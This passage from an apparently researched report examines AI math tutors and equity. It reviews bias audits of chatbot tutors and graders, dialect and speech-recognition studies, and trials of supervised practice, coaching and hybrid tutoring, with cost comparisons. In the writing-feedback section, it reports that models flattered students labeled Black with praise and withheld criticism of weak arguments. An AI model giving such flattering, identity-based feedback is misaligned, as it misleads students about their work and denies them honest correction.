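|---|---|---|
| Addresses the student's actual mistake | 0.073–0.165 | 3 of 5 |
| Gives away part of the answer | 0.037–0.097 | 0 of 5 |
| Asks for a specific next step (scaffolding) | 0.018–0.144 | 4 of 5 |
| Leaves the student with real work to do | 0.032–0.169 | 2 of 5 |
| Softens a correction | 0.022–0.073 | 0 of 5 |

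Zhao and colleagues conclude that a student's background mainly affects scaffolding (how far the tutor breaks a problem into steps) in math, and the tone of corrections in physics and chemistry. In math, the tutors' recognition of mistakes varied about as much as their scaffolding did.

Less scaffolding is a disadvantage for some students and an advantage for others. Suppose a jacket costs $60 and is on sale for 25 percent off, and a student answers that it now costs $35. A tutor that scaffolds heavily might ask for a quarter of 60 and then ask what is left to pay. A tutor that scaffolds less might say that 25 percent is not the same as 25 dollars and ask the student to try again. A student who has forgotten what a percentage is would probably get stuck after the shorter hint. But a student who made a careless slip would do better with it, because the first tutor does the planning for them.

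The effects are also smaller than they may sound. The largest r in the table for scaffolding is 0.144. If a tutor's scaffolding differed by the same amount on 100 questions and not at all on the other 807, that r would mean that about 57 of the differences favored one group and 43 favored the other. A tutor that treated students differently on every question could have the same r, because r measures how unevenly the differences split between the groups, not how common or large they are.

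Chance explains some of the effects too, because averages that ignore direction come out above zero even for a tutor with no bias. Zhao and colleagues also report each of the 100 math comparisons (five tutors, five measures and four kinds of background) separately, with a margin of error. The margin of error excludes zero in 12 of them, and chance alone would produce about 5.

The models also differed in which group they helped more. Labeling the student an immigrant or native-born changed Qwen's scaffolding in math by 0.213 in one direction and DeepSeek's by 0.261 in the other. Zhao and colleagues don't state which group a plus sign favors, so we can't tell which model gave immigrant students more support than native-born ones. But a student's experience would depend on which model the school bought.

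Four other measures described whole conversations: the number of tutor turns, the words per turn, the share of turns with a question, and the ratio of tutor words to student words. In math, most of these were below 0.10, but the share of turns with a question reached 0.143 for Qwen.

Across all three subjects, first language and immigration had larger effects than gender and income, mostly because of the physics results. In math, the average effects were close, at 0.095 for immigration, 0.083 for both first language and income, and 0.063 for gender.

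Training a model to teach did not make it treat students more equally. TutorRL's first-language effect in math was 0.144, twice that of the Qwen model it was trained from. LLaMA, the weakest of the five models, responded least to student labels, so more capable tutors aren't necessarily fairer.

When LLaMA saw only a student's name, the effects of gender and ethnicity on its math teaching were between 0.10 and 0.12, larger than the effect of any label. The audit compared Western names (Michael and Jessica) with Asian ones (Wei and Ji-Yoon). It used only one name for each combination of gender and ethnicity, so a difference could reflect either bias against a group or a quirk in how a model treats one name.

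### Simpler explanations and easier problems

Audits that compare explanations find larger differences by income. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024) reported that models write and choose different material for students of different races, incomes and disability statuses. *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach with invented profiles of college students in the United States and India, each combining facts such as race, income, type of college and disability. Four models wrote explanations for the students and chose which of five worked solutions, from easy to hard, would suit them.

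Income affected the difficulty of the material in every model, by 0.21 to 0.81 standard deviations of difficulty scores, which don't directly measure learning. The gap between the most privileged and the most marginalized profiles reached 2.55 grade levels. Even among students at Ivy League colleges, low-income rural students got explanations about 0.9 grade levels simpler.

The grade levels come from readability formulas, which count long words and long sentences. An explanation of percentages in short sentences can contain the same math, and many students would find it clearer. Choosing an easier worked solution is more worrying because the student sees easier math. If that happened in middle school, it could keep low-income students below grade level, as some teachers did in the Zearn classes.

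### Too much praise, too little criticism

The clearest evidence that models treat students differently by race comes from feedback on writing, not math. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) tested the feedback four models gave on 600 persuasive essays by eighth graders. The researchers submitted each essay once with no description of the writer and again with descriptions such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is White." They looked for words much more common in the feedback for one description than for another.

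Essay feedback to students labeled Black used words such as "great," "excellent" and "powerful" more often, and "evidence," "claim" and "unclear" less often, than feedback to students labeled white. Feedback to students labeled Hispanic or as English learners focused on correct English at the expense of their arguments. Excluding common words and words about the essay topic, the words most typical of feedback to students labeled Black made up 2.9 percent of that feedback, compared with about 1 percent of the feedback given with no label.

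Names such as Lakisha and Juan changed the feedback less, and less consistently, than race labels did. The label "white" also led to some of the language typical of feedback to Black students, though much less of it. Mentioning any race seems to prompt a model to write about identity.

Tan and colleagues connect this to earlier research, which found that teachers, especially white teachers, tend to overpraise the work of minority students and hold back criticism, partly for fear of seeming racist. Language models may have learned the same habit from text that people wrote. A student who is told that an essay is powerful may never find out that its main claim has no evidence behind it.

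A math tutor could do something similar by praising the effort behind a wrong answer and moving on. Math leaves less room for this, since 2/5 is the wrong answer to 1/2 + 1/3 for every student. The EduFair-Bench results are also somewhat reassuring, because the softening of corrections was the measure that changed least in math. But that audit did not test the labels that produced the most overpraise in the essay study.

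### What a student's own words give away

The details in a math answer can reveal a student's background even when it isn't stated. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a paper presented in April 2026, tested whether such details affect AI grading. It used two sets of solved word problems, one mentioning things like Whole Foods, Teslas and violin recitals, and the other Dollar General, pickup trucks and quinceañeras. Eight models graded each set 30 times. The correct score for both sets was 67 percent.

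Of the eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, five gave all the work a perfect score, which is a grading failure but not a bias. GPT-4o mini's scores for the richer and poorer students did not differ significantly. GPT-4 Turbo scored the richer student's work about 2 points higher, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored it about 10 points higher. In the published example, however, the richer student's answer is $23.03 and the poorer student's is $23.0. If the models were given the answers in that form, the work wasn't identical, and a strict grader had a reason to mark one down.

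A student's dialect can show in their writing. African American English, which many Black Americans speak, has its own consistent grammar, so a student explaining an answer may write "He done more than Andre". For *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues collected 394 such answers that students had typed into ASSISTments, a homework platform. They made a copy of each answer with one feature of the dialect changed to standard English, and GPT-4o graded both versions on a scale of 0 to 4.

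The average score was 1.36 for the originals and 1.39 for the copies. The margin of error rules out a penalty much above 0.13 points, so GPT-4o didn't noticeably lower scores for the dialect. But most of the copies still contained other nonstandard grammar, and one changed a student's statement that no one could pay more than $12 into a statement that anyone could.

Siedahmed and colleagues also tried a prompt that described the dialect and told the model not to penalize it. Scores rose by 0.34 points for the originals and 0.26 for the standardized copies, which they take as a sign that such instructions can help. But the new prompt also no longer required a top answer to include a complete explanation. Since scores rose almost as much for the copies, this easier standard may explain most of the increase.

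*Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*, from the online tutoring organization UPchieve, found no statistically significant racial bias in the scores that models gave. UPchieve warns that models had other weaknesses, such as flattery and sensitivity to the wording of a prompt, which could still make results less reliable for some students.

Studies of how models answer questions are less reassuring than studies of how they grade. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared replies to the same questions in African American English and standard English and found gaps in the accuracy and sophistication of the explanations. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six models tested were more likely to continue in standard English after a passage in the dialect. A tutor that did this might restate a student's reasoning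 in different grammar, and the student could mistake that for a correction of the math.

Training may be part of the cause. Developers tune chatbots with reward models, programs that score possible replies by how much people would like them. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models matched human preferences about 4 percent less accurately on text in African American English, and often scored it lower than the same text in standard English.

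*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) questions some of the data used in this research. A widely used collection pairs tweets in a minoritized dialect with standard English versions. In over 10 percent of the pairs, the original tweet has more swearing, so a model may be reacting to profanity rather than dialect. The paper's own audit generated new questions in several dialects and put them to Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Rufus gave worse answers to questions in minoritized dialects, and typos made the difference larger. Students make plenty of typos, but results from a shopping assistant are weak evidence about math tutors.

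### When the tutor has to listen

Some tutors, such as Goblins, let students speak, so they can also transcribe students' words incorrectly. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) cites research in which five leading speech recognition systems made significantly more errors with speakers of African American English than with white speakers. One cause is that speakers of the dialect often drop the last consonant in words like "cold." If a student says "least common denominator," the transcript might therefore read "lease common denominator." A language model could probably infer the right word from the rest of the sentence, but a word missing from an answer such as "it's less than a half" might be harder to recover.

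Speech recognition systems have trouble understanding children, whatever dialect they speak. *Arabic Little STT* (2025) tested OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper, on Arabic-speaking children and found the same kinds of problems that earlier research had found with English-speaking children. A Black child who speaks the dialect could be misheard because of both age and dialect. Neither study measured how often a tutor mishears such a child during math, which a school would need to know before replacing typing with speech.

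### Hints in eleven languages

Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback*, tested whether math hints work better in English or in the student's own language. They used 250 grade-school word problems in 11 languages. A small language model played the student and tried each problem. When it got one wrong, a larger model wrote a hint and the student tried again. Counting every combination of language, model and type of hint, they ran 352 versions of the experiment. They measured the improvement relative to where the student started:

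**student gain = (accuracy after hints − accuracy before hints) / accuracy before hints × 100**

The table gives the average gains, in percent, with the stronger of the two tutor models. Models have relatively little text to learn from in four of the languages (Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai) and much more in the other seven, which include English and Spanish.

| Languages, and language of the student's instructions | English hint | English hint, machine-translated | Native-language hint, tutor instructed in English | Native-language hint, tutor instructed in that language |
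|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with more text, native | 7.7 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Seven with more text, English | 7.3 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Four with less text, native | 19.9 | 11.8 | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Four with less text, English | 40.5 | 11.1 | 28.3 | 12.3 |

English hints worked best overall, by a wide margin in the four languages with less text available. In the other seven, including Spanish, the language of the hint made little difference, so a tutor's Spanish hints are probably about as useful as its English ones.

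The percentages are large partly because the starting scores were low. A student model that goes from 10 to 14 percent correct has improved by 40 percent, while one that goes from 70 to 75 percent has improved by only 7 percent, despite gaining more points.

The bigger problem is that the "student" is a language model, which may read English better than Swahili because it was trained on far more English, while a child who grew up speaking Swahili may read Swahili better. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models write weaker hints in some languages, but poor evidence that children should get hints in English. The research with real students that Grimaldi and colleagues cite supports teaching in the first language.

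### From different replies to unequal learning

A chat tutor's bias can widen a learning gap only if the tutor detects a cue to a student's race, income or language, gives a worse reply because of it, and the student learns less from reading that reply. Audits mostly study how replies change with such cues.

Current math tutors may get only weak cues about a student's background. Most of the messages that Tennessee students sent to Khanmigo were clicks or very short answers, which reveal little. Tutors that ask students to explain their reasoning, or to speak, will get many more cues. Developers can also give a tutor school records that show a student's race, income or disability, and most companies don't disclose what information they give their models, according to Tan and colleagues.

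Bias in the replies also affects only students who read them, and in Tennessee students rarely messaged Khanmigo after a mistake. If the chatbot accounted for a quarter of the 0.0072 SD those students gained per hour, which is probably an overestimate, and bias made it a fifth less useful to low-income students, they would lose about 0.0004 SD an hour, or 0.0065 SD over 18 hours of practice. In the earlier example, the difference between 12 and 4 hours of practice widened the gap by about six times as much.

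The loss would be larger if students relied on the chatbot for most of their help. It could also build up in ways this calculation does not include, for instance if years of easy praise led students to expect less of themselves. The trials of Khanmigo and NUMI were too imprecise to detect an effect this small.

Researchers could test the link directly by giving real students the same tutor and randomly varying whether it knows their background. Detecting a loss of 0.0065 SD on a year-end test would take about 740,000 students in the simplest design. Measuring whether students get the next problem right after a hint would be far more practical, because the effect of a bad hint should be largest there. The experiment would also show whether some adaptations help, such as giving English learners shorter, simpler explanations.

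### Should the tutor know who the student is?

The best argument for telling a tutor about a student is that some facts change what help is useful. A tutor told that a student speaks Spanish at home can explain a problem in Spanish while teaching the English word "denominator." A student with a reading disability may need shorter sentences to follow the same math. Tan and colleagues add that leaving this information out doesn't make a model neutral, because models can infer a student's identity from names and writing style. They argue that developers should decide openly how a tutor should respond to different students instead of pretending that it can't tell them apart.

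The argument against giving a tutor these labels is that they often lead it to rely on a stereotype instead of the student's needs. In the essay study, the label "English language learner" led models to correct students' grammar and neglect their ideas, even though the essays were the same. Race and income are even less useful to a math tutor, since neither shows which step a student got wrong. Labels can also be outdated or wrong. In EduFair-Bench, giving the tutor the wrong gender for a student usually widened the differences in its teaching.

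MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers, tells them not to enter students' names, according to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025). Leaving names out barely affects a math tutor's work, because a student's name has no bearing on fractions.

A sensible compromise is to tell the tutor what help to give without saying what group the student belongs to. For example, the instructions could say "Offer explanations in Spanish and define math terms" instead of "this student is an English learner," from which the model has to infer what help is needed. Such instructions give a model less to base stereotypes on, but nobody has tested whether they prevent them. Schools could still use data on race and income to check the tutor for bias, as Baker and colleagues recommend for predictive models.

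A school can leave out labels and names, but students will still write in their own dialect. Harvey and colleagues' method requires only the ability to chat with the product, so before signing a contract, a district could have someone ask a tutor the same fifty math questions in standard English and in the dialects its students speak, and compare the answers.

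## What makes a tutor reach the students who are behind

Students who are behind lose more from practicing too little than from any bias researchers have measured in an AI tutor's replies. Test scores have risen most when a person was in charge of the practice. In Indian boarding schools, staff who ran the sessions raised math scores by nearly half a standard deviation. Weekly coaching for teachers raised scores in Texas elementary grades, but not in grades 7 and 8, where students hardly practiced. Changes to the software alone have helped less so far. A school that buys an AI tutor but spends nothing on staff or coaching may therefore gain little from it, which is one reason to worry that poor children will get software while richer ones keep human tutors.

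### Staff who run the practice

In late 2022, the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh began offering Khan Academy to 105 government boarding schools and encouraged teachers to use it in one or two of their six weekly math lessons. Over a full school year, 56 percent of the 27,309 registered students never opened it. Internet and electricity failed, registering students took a long time, and nobody's job depended on students practicing, according to *Strengthening Implementation of Computer-assisted Learning (CAL) to Improve Student Math Outcomes*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of social programs.

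Oreopoulos and colleagues then took 83 of these schools and randomly chose 28 to get a "lab-in-charge," a staff member whose only duty was to run the practice. These staff scheduled two compulsory Khan Academy sessions a week for every class in grades 6 to 8. They fixed connections, taught students to use the computers, kept them on task and chose exercises that matched the math teacher's lessons. Students who practiced every week could earn badges, medals and earphones. The other 55 schools kept the platform and got some training and encouragement.

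Students in the staffed schools practiced for 47.4 minutes a week, compared with 7.2 minutes in the other schools. After 31 weeks they scored 0.44 SD higher in math, enough to move a median student to the 67th percentile. About 15 of the extra weekly minutes came outside school hours, when staff at an ordinary day school would have less influence.

Students in the staffed schools also mastered more skills per hour of practice, about three compared with two for the other students. Over the trial, they mastered 63 more skills than the others. At the roughly 0.003 SD per skill estimated from Khan Academy's US data, 63 skills would have raised scores by about 0.19 SD, less than half the actual gain. The rest may have come from the extra adult attention or from the closer match between practice and lessons.

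Students gained at every starting level, so the program probably did little to narrow gaps within these schools. It could narrow the gap between students in these schools and better-prepared students elsewhere, since eighth graders in Uttar Pradesh are on average about four grade levels behind. Girls and boys gained about equally, as did students in richer and poorer districts, but J-PAL reports no comparison by family income.

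The program cost about $14 per student for seven months, or $24 for a year. It would cost more in the US. One adult paid $40 an hour to supervise 20 students for the same 24 hours of practice would cost about $49 per student, not counting any of the other work.

The Tennessee trial of Khanmigo also used scheduled, supervised time, yet it raised scores by less than 0.10 SD a year. *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, by Khan Academy's founder, gives two reasons: the Tennessee students were below grade level, and many comparison students had other practice software. The first reason is weak, because the Indian students were probably further behind. The second is stronger, because the comparison students in India had Khan Academy but hardly used it.

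Scheduling a session isn't always enough to raise scores. In a trial in Brazil, teachers replaced one ordinary math class a week with Khan Academy in the computer lab (Oreopoulos, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024, *Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning Effectively*). Scores did not change on average, but they seem to have risen in classes with working computers and fallen in classes without them.

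### Coaches for teachers

A cheaper approach is to train the teachers a school already has. In Arlington, Texas, Oreopoulos and colleagues randomly assigned coaches to half of 224 math teachers in grades 3 to 8 in 2021–22. The coaches, mostly university students, met each teacher by video for about half an hour a week. They helped set up assignments, went through the practice data and pointed out students who were struggling. The goal was for each student to use Khan Academy for an hour a week.

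| | Grades 3–6 | Grades 7–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Math lessons | 70 minutes a day | 50 minutes a day |
| Average practice with a coached teacher | About 35 minutes a week | Under 10 minutes a week |
| Effect on state math test | 0.12 to 0.17 SD | Slightly negative, not significant |

The lower figure for grades 3 to 6 adjusts for differences between the students in the two groups. For all grades together, the program had no statistically significant effect.

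Elementary teachers had the same students all day and could fit practice into arrival time or enrichment periods, while middle school teachers saw each class for 50 minutes. The researchers suggest that a few minutes a week did not give older students time to go back over exercises they had failed, so the practice may have been worth less than the teaching it replaced. This limitation is serious because, nationally, income and racial gaps in math are wider at age 13 than at age 9.

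A one-week trial in seven low-performing Nashville middle schools in spring 2022 shows that older students can benefit when they get time to practice. Teachers assigned a review on Khan Academy, and each student was randomly assigned one of two topics. A week later, students scored 0.22 SD higher on the topic they had practiced. The trial compared practicing a topic with not practicing it, so it doesn't show that Khan Academy works better than a teacher's own review lesson.

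| Class's average practice that week | Gain on the practiced topic |
|---|---|
| Under 5 minutes | 0.08 SD, not significant |
| 5 to 35 minutes | 0.16 SD |
| 35 to 50 minutes | 0.27 SD |
| 50 to 100 minutes | 0.27 SD |

The paper concludes that gains are concentrated in classes that practice for at least 35 minutes a week. But classes below that level in its Nashville data also gained, which suggests a less abrupt change. Eames and colleagues, with far more data, found that gains rose steadily from the first hours of practice. A teacher who can find only 20 minutes a week has no strong reason to skip the practice, at least if it doesn't replace something better.

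In Nashville, classes that scored one SD higher on the first test practiced about five minutes more that week. In Arlington's elementary trial, gains did not differ significantly by race, ethnicity, disability or eligibility for free lunch, and every group gained between 0.08 and 0.22 SD.

Teachers whose classes practiced most had a fixed time for it and checked who was stuck. When students weren't progressing, one teacher called them to her table and found that most had skipped the videos. Few teachers relied on homework, partly because some students had no computer. One teacher said about 5 of 17 students lacked the technology or internet service at home. Scheduling practice in school lets those students take part, but limits practice to the time the school can spare.

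If a coach earns $25 an hour and spends an hour a week on each teacher, a 36-week year costs $900 per teacher. Arlington's teachers had about 49 students each, so the coaching would cost about $18 per student. Teachers may not need a coach in later years, though the trial did not test that.

### Tutors who come to the student

In hybrid tutoring, a human tutor can approach students who don't ask for help. A meta-analysis by Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found automated tutors less effective for lower-performing students than for their classmates. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, which cites that finding, divided 635 students in grades 5 to 8 at one middle school by state test scores. In the fall, they all practiced on IXL without a human tutor. In the spring, university students tutored them over Zoom twice a week during school.

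Students below their grade's median worked in groups of about four, and the tutor visited each one for seven or eight minutes a session. Students above the median shared one tutor among about ten and had to ask for help. The table gives each group's growth on the MAP test as a multiple of the national norm for their grade.

| Students | Fall, software only | Spring, with tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Below the median: tutor came to them | 1.1 | 1.8 |
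| Above the median: had to ask | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The weaker students appear to have overtaken the stronger ones in growth. But every student got a tutor in the spring, so there was no untutored group to compare them with. The winter test also marked both the end of the fall period and the start of the spring one, so if weaker students tried less hard on it than on the other tests, their fall growth would look too low and their spring growth too high.

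The study's most careful comparison is between students just above and just below the median, who were nearly identical but got different kinds of tutoring. Their growth did not differ significantly. The estimated benefit of being approached was larger for students further below the median, but this could also be due to chance. On IXL itself, the gap between the two groups near the median widened from about two skills to nearly four.

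Earlier studies point the same way but don't settle the matter. According to the same paper, Chine and colleagues (2022) found, in a study designed around equity, that students in a hybrid program had nearly double the learning gains of similar students outside it. Matching students on their records doesn't account for motivation and other things that schools don't record. Gurung and colleagues, also summarized there, found that adding human tutors to software produced no significant average gain on state tests, but students who started one SD below average gained an extra 0.15 SD.

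*Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring* (2023) covers hybrid tutoring in three urban, low-income middle schools, including one where half the students were Latino and one where all were Black. Studies like it can show whether a program works in such schools, but they would need a comparison with better-off or white students to show whether it narrows an income or racial gap.

The best trial of combining human tutors with software is a year-long randomized one by Bhatt and colleagues. Each tutor had four students and taught two while the other two used software, and the pairs switched the next day. Scores rose by 0.23 SD, compared with 0.26 SD in an earlier trial where students had a tutor every day. The combined version therefore kept most of the benefit and cost about 30 percent less.

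Remote tutoring in the middle school study's format would cost even less. At $25 an hour, a tutor who runs two 45-minute sessions a week for 36 weeks costs $1,350, which is about $340 per student in a group of four and $135 in a group of ten. By putting weaker students in the smaller groups, the policy deliberately spends more on each of them.

### Advice for the tutor

A struggling student may get a human tutor who isn't very good at explaining math. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested software that advises the tutor and never talks to the student. When a student makes a mistake, the tutor can click a button to get three suggested replies from a language model. The model follows strategies that researchers recorded from experienced teachers. The tutor can send a reply, edit it, or ask for a different approach, such as a simpler problem.

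The trial ran in spring 2024 in a southern US district, where FEV Tutor taught students by typed chat during school. The researchers randomly gave the tool to about half of 783 tutors. The 1,013 students were in grades 3 to 6 and had scored below grade level the year before. About 79 percent were Hispanic and 67 percent economically disadvantaged.

| Tutors | Students passing the end-of-lesson quiz, no tool | With the tool |
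|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% |
| Lowest-rated third | 56% | 65% |
| Least experienced third | 61% | 68% |

When the lowest-rated tutors had the tool, their students did about as well as students of the highest-rated tutors without it. Tutors who had it more often asked students to explain their thinking and relied less on general encouragement, such as "That's a good try!" Some tutors complained that its suggestions were "too smart" for the child's grade and needed rewriting.

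Tutors clicked the button about once per session, and it cost only $20 per tutor a year. If poorer schools get less experienced tutors, those schools would benefit most from it. The trial doesn't show whether it narrows gaps between students, because every student in the trial was behind, and the comparison was between tutors of different quality rather than students of different incomes.

The trial also found no significant gain on the year-end math test. It lasted less than two months, and students changed tutors from session to session, so they worked with tutors who had the tool and tutors who didn't. Wang and colleagues estimate that a full year with the tool might add 0.024 SD. Among chatbot tools, those for tutors have the clearest gains on lesson quizzes, but supervised practice without a chatbot has produced much larger gains on tests. The claim in National Student Support Accelerator's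 *Research on AI Tutoring* (2026) that tools for tutors have the strongest results so far therefore needs qualification.

### Help that opens by itself

The easiest remedy is to change the software so that students don't have to ask for help. On January 29, 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open shortly after an exercise loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often Tennessee students messaged it during exercises overall, how often they did so after a mistake, or how many messages they sent once they had started. Among students in the remedial sessions, weekly practice rose from 42 to 48 minutes between fall 2025 and spring 2026, but chats stayed at about 2.6 a week.

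All the students got the new window on the same day, so something else that reduced use could have hidden a small benefit. A large effect would probably have been visible. Even with the window open, students have to think of something to type, which many struggling students find hard. NUMI's tutor starts by asking a question about a mistake the student made, and far more of its students replied.

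Khan Academy's larger redesign works more like NUMI. According to *Built in the Open*, Khan Academy decided in January 2025, a year before the window change, to rebuild its platform. About 5,100 students in five US districts tried the new version in 2025–26, and Khan writes that all partner districts will use it this school year. Khan notes that students can still ignore Khanmigo's questions.

Khan Academy has also tested smaller changes on millions of conversations. It reports that students' success on the next problem rose by 2.7 percent when Khanmigo could see which earlier skills a student had not mastered and offered a short review before the harder problem. Students with gaps from earlier grades should gain most from such reviews. But Khan Academy guided these tests by three measures: the speed of the reply, students' success on the next problem and the quality of the conversation.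 These measures cover only students who are already talking to the tutor, so a change could improve all three without reaching students who never open it.

Automatic help doesn't add to the price of a license, which is about $15 per student a year in Tennessee. It does take class time, as the NUMI trial showed.

### Software for poor schools, tutors for rich families

All but the last of these remedies rely on people, and people cost far more than software. The worry is that schools with little money will skip the people. Step by step, the argument runs:

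1. A human tutor teaches a struggling student more math in a year than software does.
2. Software costs a small fraction of what tutors cost, so schools short of money will buy it instead of tutoring.
3. Richer families and districts can afford tutors and will keep paying for them.
4. Low-income students will therefore get the weaker help, and the income gap in math will widen even if every child has something called a tutor.

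Oreopoulos and Low write that human tutoring delivers more learning per student, and they warn against reading their results as a case for replacing tutors or teachers. The National Student Support Accelerator says that AI-led tutoring does not yet meet its standard for high-impact tutoring. But human tutoring loses much of its effect when programs grow, and not every adult teaches better than software. In an El Salvador trial described by Oreopoulos and colleagues, students who got extra lessons with Khan Academy outscored students who got extra lessons from a teacher alone by about 0.08 SD.

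The second premise is right about prices, but its claim about what schools will do is less certain. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) reports that many districts want tutoring that costs less than hiring people. Others are resisting, and an official in one district told LA School Report that its teachers must provide extra help themselves instead of leaving it to a program. Poorer schools have also been slightly slower than richer ones to adopt AI so far.

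Many schools also have no tutors for software to replace. At 20 students per full-time tutor, a district with 1,000 students who are behind would need 50 tutors, and schools often struggle to find enough even when they have the money. If the alternative is no tutoring at all, software can reduce low-income students' existing disadvantage but not increase it.

The trials differ in what the software replaced. In Tennessee it replaced worksheets and other programs in a session that kept its teacher, so students lost no human help. In Uttar Pradesh it came with an extra adult. In Brazil and in Arlington's middle schools it took time from ordinary teaching, and average scores did not rise. None of these trials tested the feared case, in which a district cancels human tutoring and gives the same students a laptop instead.

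Suppose a district has $100,000 and 1,000 students who are behind, and already schedules a remedial session with a teacher for them. Suppose also that tutoring costs $1,000 per student and raises scores by 0.30 SD, while software costs $15 per student and raises them by 0.06 SD, as in Tennessee, and that a student who gets both gains 0.36 SD.

| Plan | Cost | Students with a human tutor | Average gain |
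|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors only | $100,000 | 100 | 0.030 SD |
| Software only | $15,000 | 0 | 0.060 SD |
| Software for all, tutors with the rest | $100,000 | 85 | 0.086 SD |

Compared with tutoring 100 students, buying only software doubles the average gain and saves $85,000. But if the district would have tutored the 100 students furthest behind, those students now gain 0.06 SD instead of 0.30. A school board that looks only at the average would miss this loss. Spending the savings on tutors restores tutoring for 85 of the 100. The other 15 still gain less than they would have with a tutor, but the 900 students who had no tutor under the tutoring plan gain more.

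The software figure also depends on the teacher in the room. Without a scheduled session, students might practice for only about 4 hours a year, which would produce a gain of 0.019 SD at Khan Academy's usual rate. Software would then do worse than tutors both on average and for the students furthest behind.

The third premise is probably true, but private tutoring widens the gap whether or not schools buy software. If a fifth of better-off students have a tutor who raises their scores by 0.30 SD, the better-off group gains 0.06 SD on average. Low-income students with no tutoring would fall behind by that much each year. Supervised practice would let them keep pace if it produced the gain seen in Tennessee, while unsupervised software would make up less than a third of the difference.

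The conclusion therefore holds for a district that cuts tutors to pay for software, or that buys accounts and leaves students to use them alone, but not for one that adds supervised practice where there was no extra help before. Sal Khan, who has more reason than most to promote software, told Chalkbeat (2026) that "our biggest lever is really investing in the human systems." A district can find out which case applies to it by comparing the hours of human help that its low-income students and its lowest scorers get in the year before it buys the software and in the year after.
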